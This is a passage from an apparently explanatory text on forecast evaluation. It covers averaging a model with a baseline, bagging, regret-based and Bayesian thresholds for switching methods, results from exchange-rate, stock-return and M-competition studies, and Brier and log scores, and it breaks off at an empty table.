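Equal weights work best when the two methods are about equally accurate. Forecasters often average only methods that already seem sensible, so the best weight tends to be far from 0 or 1, and fixing it at one half loses little accuracy.

### Combining a baseline with a larger model

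Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, studied averaging forecasts from a model and a baseline that is a special case of it. When data are limited, the average can balance the error from what the baseline leaves out against the model's estimation error. Averaging would be unnecessary with unlimited data, because one of the two would already contain all the useful information.

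For one extra coefficient with signal strength θ, the best average puts a weight of 1/(1 + θ²) on the baseline and θ²/(1 + θ²) on the model. The model's weight is the same as the best fraction of the estimate to keep when shrinking it. With several extra coefficients and uncorrelated predictors, the average squared signal strength replaces θ². The best average reduces the model's added error by 1/(1 + θ²) times the sampling variance, which is half the sampling variance at the break-even point (θ = 1) but only a tenth at θ = 3.

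Clark and McCracken tried two ways of estimating the weight. The direct method replaces θ² with the squared ratio x². Since x² is too high by 1 on average, the corrected method subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. If the clinic's estimated growth is 6, the ratio is 2, and the direct method gives the model a weight of 0.8, while the corrected one gives it 0.75. If estimated growth is 3, the weights are 0.5 and 0. The corrected method is close to positive-part James-Stein shrinkage, except that it subtracts k/S instead of (k − 2)/S.

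They tested these weights on 10,000 artificial series for each of several processes resembling US inflation. The baseline predicted changes in inflation from past changes. The larger models added one, three or five coefficients for predictors such as the gap between actual and potential output. The table gives mean squared errors over 20 quarterly forecasts, relative to the baseline's. In every row but the last, the first forecast used about 80 quarters of data.

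| Extra coefficients | Full model | Directly estimated weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at break-even | 1.002 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Three, at break-even | 1.003 | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| Five, at break-even | 1.009 | 0.982 | 0.974 |
| One, realistic size | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Three, realistic size | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.866 |
| Five, realistic size | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Five, realistic size, 40 quarters of data | 1.019 | 0.963 | 0.947 |

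Averaging helps most when the model has many coefficients and little data to estimate them. In the last row, the full model is worse than the baseline, but an equal average of the two is 5% better than the baseline. With one or three strong effects, an equal average is somewhat worse than the full model, because giving the baseline half the weight leaves out too much of those effects.

Most of these improvements are small, but averaging makes a good result more likely. For forecasts a year ahead with five coefficients of realistic size, the full model beat the baseline over 20 forecasts in 54% of the artificial series. Averaging with directly estimated weights raised this share to 63%, and averaging with equal weights raised it to 69%.

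The gains were larger on real data. Clark and McCracken forecast US core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, from 1985 to 2006. Their larger models used the output gap, food and energy prices, or between one and five indexes that summarised 127 economic series. For forecasts a year ahead, the mean squared errors relative to the baseline were:

| Added predictors | Full model | Directly estimated weights | Corrected weights | Equal weights |
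|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap | 1.044 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.906 |
| Output gap, food and energy prices | 1.380 | 1.081 | 1.020 | 0.871 |
| One index | 1.034 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| Two indexes | 0.971 | 0.879 | 0.866 | 0.854 |
| Three indexes | 0.879 | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Five indexes | 1.001 | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.794 |

In the second row, the full model's squared error was 38% higher than the baseline's, but averaging the two forecasts gave a squared error 13% lower than the baseline's. This can happen when their errors tend to fall in opposite directions.

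Clark and McCracken made twelve comparisons, including those for forecasts a quarter ahead. The full model beat the baseline in six, and an equal-weight average of the two beat both in all twelve. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent successes, because every comparison uses the same two decades of inflation and the same baseline. The period was also unusually calm. Still, a forecaster in 1985 who did not know which of these models to trust would have done well to average any of them with the baseline.

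### Selecting on many resampled records

Some forecasters have to choose among many models and can't simply average two. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, compared ways of choosing when every predictor is weak. One way is to apply the Akaike criterion to all the data. Another is to pick the model that back-tests best over the later part of the data, then re-estimate it on the full sample. A less common way is to select the model on the first half of the data and estimate its coefficients on the second half, so that the estimates don't depend on the luck that got the model selected.

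They also tried each method with bagging (bootstrap aggregating). The analyst draws observations at random from the data, with replacement, until the artificial data set is as large as the original, then selects and estimates a model on it. The analyst repeats this many times and averages the resulting forecasts.

Hirano and Wright (2017), in the *Supplement to "Forecasting with Model Uncertainty"*, averaged the risk of each method over all signal strengths between −3 and 3, treating them as equally likely:

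| Method | One coefficient | One, with bagging | Three coefficients | Three, with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Akaike criterion | 1.27 | 1.01 | 3.80 | 3.03 |
| Best back-test | 1.52 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 2.84 |
| Select on one half, estimate on the other | 2.08 | 1.16 | 6.51 | 3.39 |
| Positive-part James-Stein | – | – | 2.76 | 2.78 |

Without bagging, every selection method does worse on average than always using the full model. Picking the model with the best back-test raises the average risk by about half, and splitting the data roughly doubles it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages selection, because two-thirds of the signal strengths in this range are above the break-even point. A forecaster who expected most effects to be negligible would get better results from selection.

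Back-tests do badly because their result depends on the order of the data. Suppose the clinic's yearly changes are independent draws from the same distribution. Their order then carries no information about true growth, and rearranging them leaves estimated growth unchanged, but it can change which method wins the back-test. Hirano and Wright prove that averaging over this irrelevant randomness never makes the method worse in large samples, for any loss function that penalizes errors more heavily as they grow. They average by using simulated noise, and ordinary bagging has much the same effect. In *On Inefficiency of Pseudo Out of Sample*, Diebold (2017) welcomed these results because they made his earlier argument against holding data back more precise and showed how to reduce the waste.

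Bagging also smooths the jump at a test's cut-off. At the clinic, the Akaike cut-off for estimated growth is 4.24, so estimates of 4.2 and 4.5 lead to growth forecasts of 0 and 4.5. With bagging, some artificial data sets give estimates below the cut-off and others give estimates above it, and Hirano and Wright's large-sample formula gives growth forecasts of 3.3 and 3.6.

The benefits of shrinking and averaging depend on how many predictors matter. When only one of four or more candidate predictors has any effect, splitting the data in two and bagging has a lower risk than the Akaike criterion, the full model or James-Stein shrinkage, whatever the size of that effect. James-Stein shrinkage does worse there because it shrinks the one useful coefficient as much as the useless ones.

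Hirano and Wright also found that weighting models was generally better than selecting one. One of their schemes bases the weights on the Akaike criterion. If the model has one more coefficient than the baseline, it gets a weight of 0.38 when the estimate of that coefficient is 1 standard error from zero, 0.5 at the usual cut-off of 1.41, and 0.73 at 2. Bagging has also done well in real forecasts. Jordan, Vivian and Wohar (2017), in *Forecasting market returns*, applied it to stock returns in the G7 countries and a broad set of Asian ones. It was generally more accurate than the benchmark and compared well with averaging different forecasts.

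A forecaster with only a finished track record can use the same idea by resampling the loss differences and weighting the model by the share of resampled records in which it leads. The clinic's four loss differences of 7, −9, 21 and 5 give 256 equally likely resampled records, and the model leads in 219 of them. Its weight is therefore 0.86, and combining its forecast of 138 with the baseline's 130 gives 136.8.

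For the running example's record of ten, this gives an expected loss of about 0.82, which is only slightly better than equal weights but clearly better than picking the leader. The result is the same if the baseline is the better method. If the two methods were equally accurate, equal weights would do better. Resampling single forecasts assumes that the loss differences are independent, so with overlapping forecasts the weight would be too close to 0 or 1.

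### When to leave a forecast out

Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a lower expected loss than using the better method alone only if the other method isn't much worse. If their errors are uncorrelated, the worse method's mean squared error can be up to three times the better one's. If the correlation is 0.84, it can be only about 18% larger. In the running example it was 25% larger, which is why equal weights didn't quite beat the better method.

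Sometimes the forecaster can tell that a forecast is broken without looking at its record. If someone types an extra zero and the clinic's model forecasts 1,380 patients instead of 138, averaging it with the baseline's 130 gives 755. The forecaster should correct the mistake or use the baseline. If the clinic is about to close half its consulting rooms, a no-change forecast doesn't account for the closure, however good its past record. If an estimated model occasionally explodes, as some of Diebold and Kilian's did, the forecaster needs to limit how far its forecast can stray before averaging it with another.

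Taking the median of three or more forecasts protects against one absurd value, but the median of two is the same as their average and offers no such protection.

Averaging also can't remove an error that the forecasts share. If the baseline and the model both use patient counts that omit a new branch of the clinic, both forecasts will be too low, and so will any average of them.

The forecaster should have a reason other than recent misses for dropping a forecast, such as a data error or a known change that the method can't account for. Someone who drops a method after two bad years is choosing between methods based on only two years of results.

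## How strong the evidence should be before switching to the model

A forecaster who must commit to one method can err by adopting a model that is worse than the baseline or by keeping a baseline that is worse than the model. The harm depends on the true difference in performance between the two. Adopting a model that is 1% worse does little harm, but rejecting one that is 30% better does a lot.

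### The worst-case regret of a threshold

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calculates the regret of a choice between two options as the probability of picking the worse one times how much worse it is. He takes this from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950.

Suppose the forecaster switches to the model when the observed mean loss difference exceeds c standard errors. Let Δ be the model's true advantage, also in standard errors. With Φ defined as before, the regret in standard errors is

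Δ × Φ(c − Δ) if the model is better

|Δ| × Φ(−c − |Δ|) if the baseline is better

Since Δ is unknown, one option is to compare rules by their largest regret, a criterion Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Economists compared the pretest cut-offs this way.

A forecaster who follows the better record uses c = 0. As with the pretest rule, regret is greatest when the true advantage is moderate. It peaks at an advantage of 0.75 standard errors, where the forecaster picks the worse method 23% of the time and the regret is 0.17 standard errors. With a one-sided 5% test, regret is greatest when the model is better by 1.46 standard errors. The forecaster still keeps the baseline 57% of the time, and the regret is 0.84 standard errors.

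| Threshold in standard errors | Worst regret from wrongly keeping the baseline | Worst regret from wrongly adopting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (follow the better record) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 1.645 (5% test) | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 2.33 (1% test) | 1.27 | 0.001 |

The test protects almost completely against bad models, but its overall worst-case regret is five times that of following the better record. In the running example, where the standard error is 0.316 after ten forecasts, the worst-case regret is 0.26 for the test and 0.05 for following the better record. The model's true advantage of 0.2 is close to the value at which following the better record has its highest regret, and even there the test's regret is three times as large.

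Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare a new treatment with standard care. They usually recommend the new treatment only if a test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better. Manski and Tetenov calculated the worst-case regret of this practice for treatments that either succeed or fail. Over a wide range of trial sizes and designs, choosing the treatment with the better average result always came much closer to the best possible decision than relying on common tests did.

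The record length needed also changes when the goal is to limit regret. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, argue that statistical power is at most loosely connected to choosing well, and propose making a trial large enough to keep regret low. In the running example, a forecaster who uses whichever method has the better record needs about 12 forecasts to keep the worst-case regret below 0.05, while one who requires significance at the 5% level needs about 280. Detecting the model's advantage with 80% power took 155 forecasts.

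These figures use a normal approximation. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived exact results for treatment trials. In many cases the rule with the smallest worst-case regret was close to choosing the treatment with the better record, but in small samples and under certain designs the two differed substantially. The value of 0.17 is therefore only a rough guide for a record of five or ten.

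Another weakness of following the better record is that a single outcome can reverse the decision. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives the example of a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures. Under the rule, everyone would get the treatment, but if one success had been a failure, nobody would. The paper therefore proposes judging rules by a nonlinear function of regret instead of by average regret. At the clinic, the four loss differences add up to 24, so one more year with a difference of −25 would make the manager return to the baseline. Averaging the two forecasts avoids such reversals, but it isn't possible when, for example, the manager can pay for only one forecasting system.

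### Unequal costs of error

The case for a threshold of zero assumes that a given loss of accuracy matters equally whichever mistake caused it. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) drops this assumption for choices between a status quo with known results and an innovation observed only in a limited sample.

The same approach gives a threshold for forecasters. If a forecaster considers each unit of regret from adopting a bad model three times as serious as a unit from keeping a bad baseline, the threshold that minimises the larger of the two weighted regrets is 0.4 standard errors. If the factor is ten, the threshold is 0.85. A 5% test minimises the larger weighted regret only if the factor is about 100, and a 1% test only if it is nearly 1,000. Factors this large may be reasonable for a drug with possible fatal side effects, but it's hard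 to see why a clinic's patient forecast would need them.

Ordinary switching costs don't justify such a factor either, because the forecaster can subtract them from the model's lead. If the cost of installing the clinic's model is equivalent to 50 units of squared error and the manager will use it for ten forecasts, the model has to be better by 5 units per forecast. Its observed lead of 6 is just enough for a manager who chooses the method with the better record after costs.

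Sometimes forecasting too low costs more than forecasting too high, or the reverse. Suppose that, because of overtime, each patient above the forecast costs the clinic three times as much as each patient below it. In year six the baseline forecast 114 patients, the model forecast 121, and 118 came. The baseline was four too low, at a cost of 12, and the model was three too high, at a cost of 3, so the model was better by 9. If idle staff were the more expensive problem by the same ratio, the baseline's error would cost 4 and the model's 9. The loss function should include this difference in costs. Raising the threshold instead would make it harder to switch to the model in both situations, including the one where its tendency to forecast high is an advantage.

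### A Bayesian threshold

Worst-case regret does not depend on how plausible each possible advantage of the model is. If most models of a certain kind have done worse than naive baselines, a forecaster has reason to doubt the next one before seeing its record. A Bayesian rule combines this earlier experience with the new model's record.

Express the model's advantage as a percentage of the baseline's mean squared error. Suppose the forecaster's prior for the true advantage is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and the record shows an advantage of d with a standard error of s. The best estimate of the true advantage is an average of m and d, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

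expected advantage = (m/t² + d/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²) = (ms² + dt²) / (s² + t²)

The model is the better bet when this is positive, which happens when

d > −m × s²/t²

If m is zero, the threshold is zero and the forecaster uses whichever method has the better record. If m is negative, the threshold rises with the square of the standard error.

Suppose models of this kind are 5% worse than the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, so that 31% of them are better. The thresholds are:

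| Standard error of the record | Bayesian threshold | The same, in standard errors | Threshold of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.45% | 0.15 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 32% (ten forecasts in the running example) | 50% | 1.6 | 52% |

When the track record is precise, even a mildly sceptical forecaster should switch to the model if it has almost any lead over the baseline. After only ten forecasts, the record is so noisy that the same scepticism requires nearly as large a lead as a 5% significance test would, so the forecaster would almost always keep the baseline.

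Even when the model's lead passes the threshold, most of that lead is luck. If the standard error is 10% and the model leads by 12%, its expected advantage is 3.5% and it has a 69% chance of really being better. That justifies switching to the model, but not claiming that it is 12% better.

The same formula can include switching costs. If the model must be better than the baseline by K to be worth adopting, the threshold becomes K + (K − m)s²/t². With K = 2% and a standard error of 10%, the threshold rises from 5% to 9%.

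### The unstated prior in a significance test

Kunst argues that following a comparison of track records with a significance test gives the baseline extra prior weight that nobody has stated or defended. The forecaster has to use one of the methods, and Kunst thinks neither has to be the default. He compares the practice to testing whether a difference in the Akaike criterion is significant. The criterion already penalises complexity, so such a test adds a second penalty of unknown size.

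Costantini and Kunst estimate that in large samples the Akaike criterion has about a 14% chance of wrongly adding a useless coefficient. By their calculation, the double penalty of also requiring an independent 5% test to favour the model would reduce that chance to 0.7%. The true figure is higher because the two steps use the same data and aren't independent, but it is still well below the 5% error rate that most people running such a test have in mind.

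Under the Bayesian formula, the test's threshold of 1.645 standard errors is justified if the prior mean is −1.645 × t²/s, where t is the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard error. If s equals t, the forecaster must believe beforehand that the model has only a 5% chance of being better. If s is twice t, as in a short record, that chance is 21%, which many forecasters could accept. If s is 0.3 times t, as in a long record, the chance is about one in 50 million. Keeping the 5% level as the record grows therefore implies an increasingly strong prior belief that the model is worse.

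The effect of this prejudice depends on which model it favours. In Kunst's simulations with records of ten forecasts, adding the test generally improved the next forecast when AR(1), which uses only the previous value, was the baseline. He attributes this to the robustness of AR(1) forecasts. When MA(1) was the baseline instead, the test made forecasts worse wherever the data depended mainly on the previous value. Kunst concludes that the effect of the test is uncertain for a forecaster who doesn't know the true process.

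The main argument for the test is that people search for models but not for baselines. By the time a model has a published record, its builder may have discarded several others, while the no-change forecast was there from the start. In Bayesian terms, this is a reason to shrink the model's lead by an amount that depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Suppose a builder draws ten models at random from the prior above and scores each on an independent record with a standard error of 10%. The best will show an average lead of 17%, but its true advantage will average only 6%, which is still enough to justify adopting it. If the ten candidates are instead minor variations of one model, with true advantages that vary by only 2% around the same mean of −5%, the threshold for switching rises to 125%. No record can reach it, because even a perfect model reduces the squared error by only 100%.

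Kunst treats institute directors' taste for sophisticated models as a reason not to handicap those models. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar observations. They suggest that complex methods remain in use despite poor accuracy because journals reward them, forecasters can use them to support a client's existing plans, and clients find incomprehensible methods reassuring. If they are right, the existence of a sophisticated model is little evidence that it is accurate.

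Both sides would benefit from stating the prior openly. Kunst himself suggests getting one by repeating the simple comparison over many similar economies when a forecaster can't tell which of two models is better for one country's output.

### Exchange rates

In 1983, Meese and Rogoff compared several exchange-rate models with a no-change forecast, using forecasts one to twelve months ahead that covered late 1976 to mid-1981. Three of the models explained the dollar's value against the mark, the yen, the pound and a basket of currencies by quantities such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff even gave these three models the actual later values of their inputs, which no real forecaster would have had. None of the models did significantly better than no change. For the dollar–pound rate a year ahead, the root mean squared error was about 10% for the no-change forecast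 and about 14% for the three economic models.

This record is short on its own, since less than five years contain only four separate year-ahead outcomes. The result has become a strong reason for scepticism mainly because economists tried for decades to overturn it and struggled to do so convincingly.

Some later tests favour the models, but their results depend on choices the researchers made. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list the estimation windows in well-known exchange-rate studies, which range from 42 to 216 observations. Most researchers report results for only one window. Searching over windows produces false successes, as searching over sample splits does. A researcher who picks one window arbitrarily may miss a relationship that holds for only part of the period.

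Inoue and Rossi calculate the test for a range of window sizes and compare the largest or the average result with a threshold that accounts for trying many windows. When they apply this method to recent exchange-rate models, they find stronger evidence of predictive ability than the original studies did. In several cases the improvement over the no-change forecast appears with small windows, and they think this may be because the underlying relationships change over time.

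This should make a forecaster somewhat less pessimistic, but it doesn't show which model to use today. If a relationship lasts only a few years, the forecaster has to recognise it from a short record before it disappears. Some of the favourable evidence also comes from tests that use the Clark-West adjustment. Molodtsova and Papell used it in 2009 and found short-term predictability for 11 of 12 currencies, but the adjusted test can favour a model whose forecasts are less accurate than the baseline's.

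### Stock returns

For stock returns, the usual baseline is the average of all past returns. In 2008, Welch and Goyal tested more than a dozen popular predictors of the US equity premium (the return on stocks above that on safe assets), including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They re-estimated each model as new data arrived and compared its forecasts with the historical average. Most of the models did worse, and had done so for about thirty years. Welch and Goyal concluded that the models would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

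Campbell and Thompson replied that year that a sensible investor would not have used these models without restrictions. In theory, a high dividend yield predicts high returns, so the investor would ignore an estimate with the opposite sign. They would also replace a negative forecast of the equity premium with zero, because nobody would hold risky stocks if they expected to earn less than the safe return. With these restrictions, most predictors did slightly better than the historical average.

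A smoothed ratio of earnings to prices reduced the mean squared error of monthly stock return forecasts by 0.43%. That is tiny by the usual standards, but returns are so noisy that even this gain is valuable. Campbell and Thompson calculated that an investor who adjusted stock holdings to the forecast could have raised the average monthly return by about a third, partly by taking more risk when the forecast was high.

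No significance test could reliably confirm such an advantage. If the model's errors are unrelated to its forecasts, the standard error of the improvement is about 2√(R/n), where R is the true proportional improvement and n is the number of forecasts. With fifty years of monthly data, the standard error is 0.54%, which is larger than the improvement. A test would need nearly 500 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An investor therefore has to rely largely on theory and results from other markets, and the plausible advantages here are a fraction of 1% rather than 10%.

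Researchers still disagree about the value of more complex models of returns. In a paper revised in May 2025, Daniel Buncic challenges earlier research in which investment performance improved as machine-learning models became more complex, even when the inputs far outnumbered the observations. CXO Advisory describes the paper in *Complexity, or Simplicity?*

### Forecasting competitions and reviews

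Exchange rates and stock returns are unusually hard to predict, partly because traders act on any pattern they find. The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have organised since 1982, cover a much wider range of business, economic and demographic data. Contestants forecast many series whose later values the organisers hold back.

In the first competition, with 1,001 series, simple methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones. In an example Green and Armstrong give from 997 of those series, simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones less weight, had a 12.4% lower error than a Bayesian forecasting method. The Global Treasurer's *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018) reported that Makridakis and colleagues still found an advantage for simpler techniques in 2018, when they compared eight machine-learning methods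 with eight statistical ones.

Complex methods then started to win. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and its error was almost 10% lower than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the benchmark. In the M5 competition of 2020, contestants forecast 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The winner averaged models made of many small decision trees, and its error was about 22% lower than the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. But only 7.5% of the more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark.

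The M5 result suggests a prior for the model's advantage over the baseline that has a negative mean and a wide spread. A randomly chosen entry was likely to lose to exponential smoothing, but the best entries were far better. The tens of thousands of related series also gave contestants much more data for fitting their models, and the organisers much more for judging them, than one annual series would.

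Green and Armstrong reviewed comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods published up to 2015, and found 97 in 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers with numerical results, the complex methods' errors were 27% higher on average. To guard against a one-sided selection, Green and Armstrong looked mainly for studies in which complexity had helped and asked other researchers for contrary evidence.

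Two features of the review limit how far its average applies. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, so a transparent model with twenty inputs can count as simple, although it is a model in the sense used here. They had also long argued for simplicity and rated the methods' complexity themselves, and the researchers behind one study disagreed with their reading of its neural-network results. However, they published all their ratings so that readers could check them.

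In a companion article, *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) advise forecasters to be conservative, meaning to stay consistent with existing knowledge. Of 105 papers with relevant experiments, 102 supported their 28 guidelines, but for about half of the guidelines with a measured benefit, that benefit was measured in only one paper. One of the better-supported guidelines is to reduce the estimated trend when a series is variable or unstable, which lowered errors by 12% on average in eight papers. Another is to include all important variables, which lowered errors by 45% on average in four papers, so the advice sometimes favours the larger model.

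Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept this advice for the average case but show where it fails. They forecast 998 monthly series from the third M competition. Exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually levels off was the most accurate method overall. ARIMA, a more flexible family of models based on past values and past shocks, came second in almost every group of series. ARIMA was about 35% better than simpler forms of smoothing on series where the ranking of the methods had stayed much the same during a 42-month validation period.

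ARIMA had been the most accurate method on 224 of the series during validation. On those series it continued to perform very well over the next 36 months, although smoothing with a levelling trend was about as good. A 42-month record was therefore useful for deciding which methods to trust, but it did not establish that the most accurate one was better than its closest rival.

Pretrained forecasting networks are a recent challenge to exponential smoothing. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested a small version of Chronos, a network that has learned from a large collection of series and needs no fitting to a new one. He used 36 series from 19 public data sets and forecast each from eight starting dates. The table gives each method's mean absolute error relative to that of a seasonal no-change rule on earlier data:

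| Method | All series | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Theta, a simple method with a reduced trend | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Seasonal no change | 1.44 | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Last value plus average growth | 2.16 | 2.27 | 2.05 |

Chronos was significantly better than every simple method across all series combined. Its advantage over exponential smoothing was significant for series with weaker trends but not for those with stronger ones. Cherif calls the result for stronger trends a tie, but Chronos still had a 15% lower average error, and 18 series are too few to rule out a real advantage of that size. Exponential smoothing also looks worse in this table than it usually was because it failed badly on two data sets, with errors of 5.7 and 6.9.

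To find out why Chronos did well, Cherif generated artificial series with known trends. Exponential smoothing reproduced about 100% of the slope of a straight trend and 98% of the slope of an exponential one, while Chronos reproduced only 80% and 36%. Chronos in effect shrank its forecasts towards no change, which helps when an apparent trend is mostly noise.

This evidence is encouraging for one complex method, but probably too favourable. The data sets are public, several are standard examples in forecasting courses, and Cherif does not examine whether the network was trained on any of them.

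### Choosing a prior

These results don't yield a single prior, because reviewers and contestants mostly measured absolute or percentage errors, and the methods they called simple range from a no-change forecast to an average of several smoothing techniques. The results can be roughly converted to squared error by assuming that all errors differ by the same proportion. Green and Armstrong's 27% increase in error would then correspond to a 61% higher mean squared error. The M4 winner's squared error would be about 19% lower than the benchmark's, and the M5 winner's about 40% lower.

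A standard deviation of 10% is therefore too small for models in general. It suits a choice between two methods that have both survived earlier scrutiny. The width of the prior affects the threshold at least as much as its mean:

| Prior mean and standard deviation | Chance that the model is better | Threshold if s = 10% | Threshold if s = 20% | Threshold if s = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5%, 5% | 16% | 20% | 80% | Over 100% |
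| −5%, 10% | 31% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| −5%, 20% | 40% | 1.3% | 5% | 13% |
| −20%, 30% | 25% | 2.2% | 9% | 22% |

The last prior is the closest to the results of the reviews and competitions. A forecaster who holds it expects the typical model to be much worse than the baseline, but needs a smaller lead to switch than someone who thinks models are only 5% worse and all much alike. This is because a large lead probably reflects a real difference if models range from very good to very bad, and luck if they are all about equally mediocre.

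The exchange-rate results are a better guide than M5 for a single annual series with a handful of observations. M5 and the tests of pretrained networks are more relevant to a model that has learned from thousands of similar series. A forecaster who can't decide which group a model belongs to should calculate the threshold for both. If the observed lead exceeds both thresholds or neither, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. If the lead lies between them, the decision depends on judgement, and the forecaster should say so.

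### Events absent from the record

All these thresholds assume that future loss differences will resemble past ones. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, criticise judging a method only by its accuracy on data held back from fitting. They want analysts to calculate regret over every combination of past and future the analysts consider possible, including those in which the future differs from the past. They cite the statistician David Cox, who thought purely empirical prediction was reasonable when new cases closely resemble the old data, but that it became increasingly tentative under different conditions unless the forecaster understood the underlying process.

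If the model's future advantage could differ from its past advantage by up to 0.1 in either direction, even an unlimited record leaves some risk. Someone who chooses the method that did better in the past can have a regret of nearly 0.1, because a model that was barely ahead may fall almost 0.1 behind.

Rare events are the most serious case. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.2 in ordinary years but loses by 5 in a year with a major disruption. The two methods are equally good on average if the chance of a disruption is 3.8% a year, and the baseline is better if the chance is higher. At 3.8%, about two-thirds of ten-year records would contain no disruption, and the model would appear clearly superior in most of them. Ten years without a disruption can't rule out a much higher chance either, since a yearly risk of 26% would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none.

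An event missing from the track record can also favour the model, as the pandemic favoured professional forecasters over the no-growth baseline. If the clinic's model includes the number of doctors in the district and the baseline doesn't, a wave of retirements would make the baseline much less accurate, even if it had done well while staffing was stable.

The forecaster therefore has to estimate the effect of such events separately. With a probability p of the event, the expected advantage is

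(1 − p) × advantage in ordinary years + p × advantage in the event

The forecaster can estimate the first advantage from the record. For the second, the forecaster can give the model the inputs it would receive in a disruption and check whether its forecasts remain plausible. The probability of a disruption has to come from longer histories or from similar cases elsewhere. The clinic may have had no epidemics in its ten years of records, but a health authority with data on 200 clinics will have seen many.

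## Judging records made of resolved questions

Forecasts of rare events are usually probabilities, such as a 4% chance of an epidemic next year, and a single outcome can't prove such a forecast right or wrong. Many track records, including most about AI, consist of probabilities for questions that later resolve yes or no. Comparing these records requires a loss that works for probabilities.

### Scores for probabilities

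The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts, with outcomes coded 1 or 0 as before. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores.

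The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, lowering its forecast probability from 5% to 1% raises the Brier score from 0.90 to 0.98, but raises the log score from 3.0 to 4.6. A forecast of 0% gives an infinite log score.

Both scores reward honesty. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, splits the expected squared error on a question into two parts. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, it is

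p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. Absolute error lacks this property, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying so and only 0.30 from saying 0%.

The first part of the formula depends on the question, not the forecaster. Even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.05 on events with a 5% chance, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable.

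Kučinskas and colleagues propose a more readable version of the Brier score, the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the score, expressed as a percentage. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%. They claim the index rewards honesty as reliably as the Brier score does, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the absolute error, which doesn't reward honesty as reliably. The problem mostly disappears with many questions.

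When the answer to a question is a number or a date, the forecaster gives a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score averages the Brier scores for a large set of yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold the value might stay below. Suppose forecasters predict the best AI system's score next year on a test marked from 0 to 100%, and the outcome is 70%. A forecast spread evenly over the whole range scores 0.123, and one spread evenly between 40% and 80% scores 0.058. If a forecaster names a single value with certainty, the score is the absolute error as a share of the range.

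### Why 50% is too weak a baseline

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that each of five clinics will exceed its capacity next winter. In past winters, 20% of clinics did. One baseline gives every clinic a 50% chance, and the other uses the base rate of 20%.

| Clinic | Forecast | Over capacity? | Forecaster's loss | Loss of 50% | Loss of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
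| 2 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | | 0.172 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A skill score is 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score), the share of the baseline's loss that the forecaster avoids. Here it is 31% against the 50% baseline and −7.5% against the base rate, so the forecaster did worse than someone who knew nothing about the individual clinics. By the log score, the forecaster (0.504) beats the 50% baseline (0.693) but does slightly worse than the base rate (0.500).

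Five questions are too few to show whether the forecaster or the base rate is better. The mean loss difference is −0.012, with a standard error of 0.096, and the forecaster would have come out ahead by forecasting 50% instead of 60% for the fourth clinic.

If a share r of events happens, always stating r gives a Brier score of r(1 − r). The rarer the events, the more skilful this looks against 50%:

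| Share of events that happen | Brier score of the base rate | Apparent skill against 50% |
|---|---|---|
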